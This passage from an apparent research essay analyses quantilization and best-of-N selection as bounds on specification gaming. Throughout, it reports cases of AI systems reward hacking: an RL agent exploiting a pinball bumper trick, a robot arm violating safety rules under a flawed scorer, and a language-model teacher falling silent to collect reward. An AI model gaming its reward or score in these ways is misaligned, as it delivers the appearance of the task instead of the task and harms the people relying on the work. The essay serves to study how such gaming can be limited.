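The bound is much more useful against conduct that people rarely engage in. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which the high-scoring hack left cars stopped indefinitely on the on-ramps. Human drivers almost never do that, so a system held close to human driving would almost never do it either.

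A small calculation shows how the value of selection depends on the base rate. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model can give a good answer, a mediocre one or a hack, with true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed score ranks the hack just above the good answer. The example gives the hack a base probability of 2% and the other two 49% each. Raising the hack to 20%, with 40% for each of the others, changes the average true value as follows:

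| Method | Hack at 2% | Hack at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Always taking the highest score | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When the hack is rare, both quantilizers do better than plain imitation, and the gentler one does best. When one answer in five is a hack, the gentler quantilizer does barely better than imitation, and the stricter one does as badly as full optimization.

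*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reaches a similar result for a system that can settle in any of many states, some of which report a false reward. If c is the share of false states and the system picks at random among those above the best threshold, its loss in the worst case is

loss ≤ 1 − (1 − √c)²

on a scale where 1 is everything it could have gained. At c = 0.1% the loss is at most about 0.06. At 4.5% it could reach 0.38, and at 44% it could reach 0.89. The proof assumes that high rewards are reasonably plentiful, and it counts states rather than how often people choose them, so plugging in human rates is only an analogy. It does suggest that a guarantee which looks excellent at one in a thousand is already poor at the rates found in Chicago.

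All of this assumes the system chooses only once. The Chicago rate covers a class's tests over a whole year, so the 45% would apply to a system that makes a single choice about how to handle them all. If a system quantilizes each step separately, the probability of breaking the rules can rise by up to a factor of ten at every step. Suppose people open sealed test booklets 1% of the time, and 1% of those who do then change answers. People would do both 0.01% of the time. A system with q = 0.1 at both steps could do both up to 1% of the time, a hundredfold increase, and a third step would allow a thousandfold increase. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

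### Carey's test on human recordings

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks for which he had recordings of people. The most relevant is Video Pinball, an old Atari game in which a player can run up points without playing much pinball by trapping the ball between the upper-right bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. Carey assumed that the designer wanted high scores but not this trick. The proxy score was the game's own score, and the true score was that score minus a penalty for the time the ball spent between the bumpers.

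He took 380 recorded human games from a public collection. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the games by score, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to copy what the players did in them. He also trained a plain imitator on all the games, and trained a reinforcement learning system to get the highest score it could.

The reinforcement learning system found the trick and did badly on the true score. The quantilizers did better than it but somewhat worse than the plain imitator. The same happened in Mountain Car, where a car has to drive out of a valley. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, where a one-legged figure has to move forward, and only at q = 0.01. These results don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks.

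Pinball fit the theory best, because the trick could only lower the true score, as the guarantee requires. But the guarantee is for an ideal quantilizer, and Carey had to approximate one by training on a sample. With 380 games, the top tenth is 38 games and the top hundredth is about four, very little for a network to learn from. Training on higher-scoring games did not clearly raise even the in-game score, so the quantilizers may have done poorly because of too little data rather than too much gaming.

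Carey does not report how often the human players used the bumper trick, so we can't tell whether selection made it more common, or by how much. The experiment therefore does not test the bound against a known human rate.

In his version of the theory, such a rate would help in choosing between a quantilizer and a plain imitator. Let k be the average hidden harm of what the demonstrators do, meaning harm that the proxy score misses. A quantilizer's hidden harm is then at most k ÷ q, against k for a plain imitator. The quantilizer has the better guarantee only if selection raises the average proxy score by more than k × (1/q − 1), which is 9k at q = 0.1. If people game 4.5% of the time and each instance does one point of harm, k is 0.045, so the average score has to rise by more than 0.4 points.

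### Later tests of related methods

Engineers more often use best-of-N selection, in which a system draws N candidate actions from a model and takes the one with the highest score. A similar limit applies, because an action can be chosen only if it is among the candidates, and drawing N candidates makes that at most N times as likely as drawing one. Ten candidates correspond roughly to q = 0.1.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, applied this to a model that controls a simulated robot arm. They gave it 60 tasks with safety rules, such as not touching a simulated human hand, and put deliberate errors into the program that scored the candidates. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the share of runs finished safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect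 scorer, the same increase would have cut violations to 4.5%. Selection with a flawed score therefore still helped on average, but the errors prevented most of the possible reduction in violations.

Selecting for high scores increased violations on some tasks. When the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from 40% of runs with five candidates to 80% with 50, but each figure comes from only ten runs, and Khattar and colleagues picked this task because it showed the effect strongly. The robot also chose a new action every five steps, up to 40 times in a run, so a limit on each choice barely limited the run as a whole. Choosing at random among high-scoring candidates, instead of always taking the top one, reduced violations modestly, from 7.8% to 5.2% with one type of scoring error and from 9.8% to 8.2% with another.

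*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common pattern in which the true value rises as selection gets stronger, then falls once selection passes some threshold. The true value may also fall from the start. Which happens depends on how the hacks rank and how common they are in the base model, as with the hack at 2% and at 20%.

Another way to keep a system near its source is to limit how far it can depart from it in total. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested this with a language model that played a teacher talking to a student. A program rewarded the teacher for how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Under training, the teacher used most of its allowed departure early on to switch to saying nothing. Both then stayed silent, and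 the teacher kept receiving the reward for empty replies. Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original model's conversation over the trained teacher's in 85% to 89% of them.

Under the smaller budget, a conversation could become very roughly 22,000 times as likely as it was under the original model. Cohen and his co-authors doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations behind the model had a teacher who kept silent like that. A model trained on people gives some probability to simple things that people would never do, because it can't rule them out, and selecting for high scores can find them. So the conversations stayed within the limit when compared with the original model, but probably not when compared with people.

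This limit was much looser than a 0.1-quantilizer's. The two budgets tested were 10 and 20, while a 0.1-quantilizer would use at most 2.3 units (the natural logarithm of 10) over a whole conversation. The result is a warning about strong selection and about mistaking a model's habits for people's. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help whenever it is unsure what a person would do. In theory, the limit would then be measured against real people's behavior instead of the model's. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator efficiently. It would also rule out only what the demonstrators never do, so it would not prevent something they do one time in twenty.

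Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such cap unless developers add one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that training them to reason raised their rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The rate less than tripled in every pair, well under the tenfold limit of a 0.1-quantilizer, but nothing in the training guaranteed that it would stay under that limit.

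### Whether copied gaming does much harm

There is a good case for not worrying too much about this, because institutions can survive most of the gaming that people do often. A teacher adds a point to the mark of a pupil who would otherwise fail, a driver rolls through an empty junction, or a child reads one sentence and counts it as having done the reading. Schools, tax offices and journals already deal with such conduct and have some defences against it. Staying close to human behaviour gives the most protection against conduct that hardly any human record contains, which is also the conduct people worry about most in powerful AI systems. If 1 clerk in 100,000 would sabotage the payroll to meet a target, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000 choices.

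The bound on harm supports the same conclusion. Ten times the average harm clerks do by fudging waiting times is bad, but it is limited and familiar, and an employer could decide in advance whether to accept it.

The much larger scale of AI systems, which is the usual reply, adds harm only if a system does more work than the people it replaces, games more often, or games in a more damaging pattern. If 250 clerks together handle a million records a year and falsify 2% of them, they produce 20,000 false records, and a system that takes over the same work and falsifies at the same rate produces the same number.

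All three seem likely to happen somewhere. Work tends to expand when it costs less. A 0.1-quantilizer could turn the 20,000 into as many as 200,000. The pattern could change because 250 clerks have different habits, and some of them are honest, whereas copies of one system treat similar cases alike. Volkswagen's software rigged about 11 million diesel cars in the same way. If the New York schools had used a system that lifted every near miss, about 211,000 exams would have passed over those seven years instead of 93,000, and colleges would have learned very little from a score of 65. But a single system is easier to correct than 250 clerks. Tesla removed its programmed rolling stop from more than 50,000 cars with one update.

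People also hold back because they fear being caught, and a system has no career to lose. For plain imitation this objection is weaker than it sounds. The fear shaped what people did, so the recordings already contain the restraint, and a faithful copy will reproduce it without any fear of its own. The restraint disappears under selection. Zurich's students often claimed four francs when they could have claimed five, probably so as not to look like liars. But up to 22% of those who had rolled something else did claim the full five, and a 0.1-quantilizer that ranked reports by payout would do it every time. A proxy score that leaves out the risk of disgrace ranks the brazen lie above the careful one. (The brazen lie is at least easier to spot.)

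Plain imitation of people who game a little seems tolerable in work where such gaming already happens and somebody checks. I would be much more wary of adding selection where the honest route often fails, because the conditional rates there can already exceed q. Making q larger helps only so far. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that reducing the pressure on an unreliable score does not make it reliable. In New York, the papers with raised scores ranked high only while the pupils' own teachers decided who had passed. If graders at another school had set the score, a teacher's extra point would have gained the pupil nothing, and a quantilizer would not have favored it.
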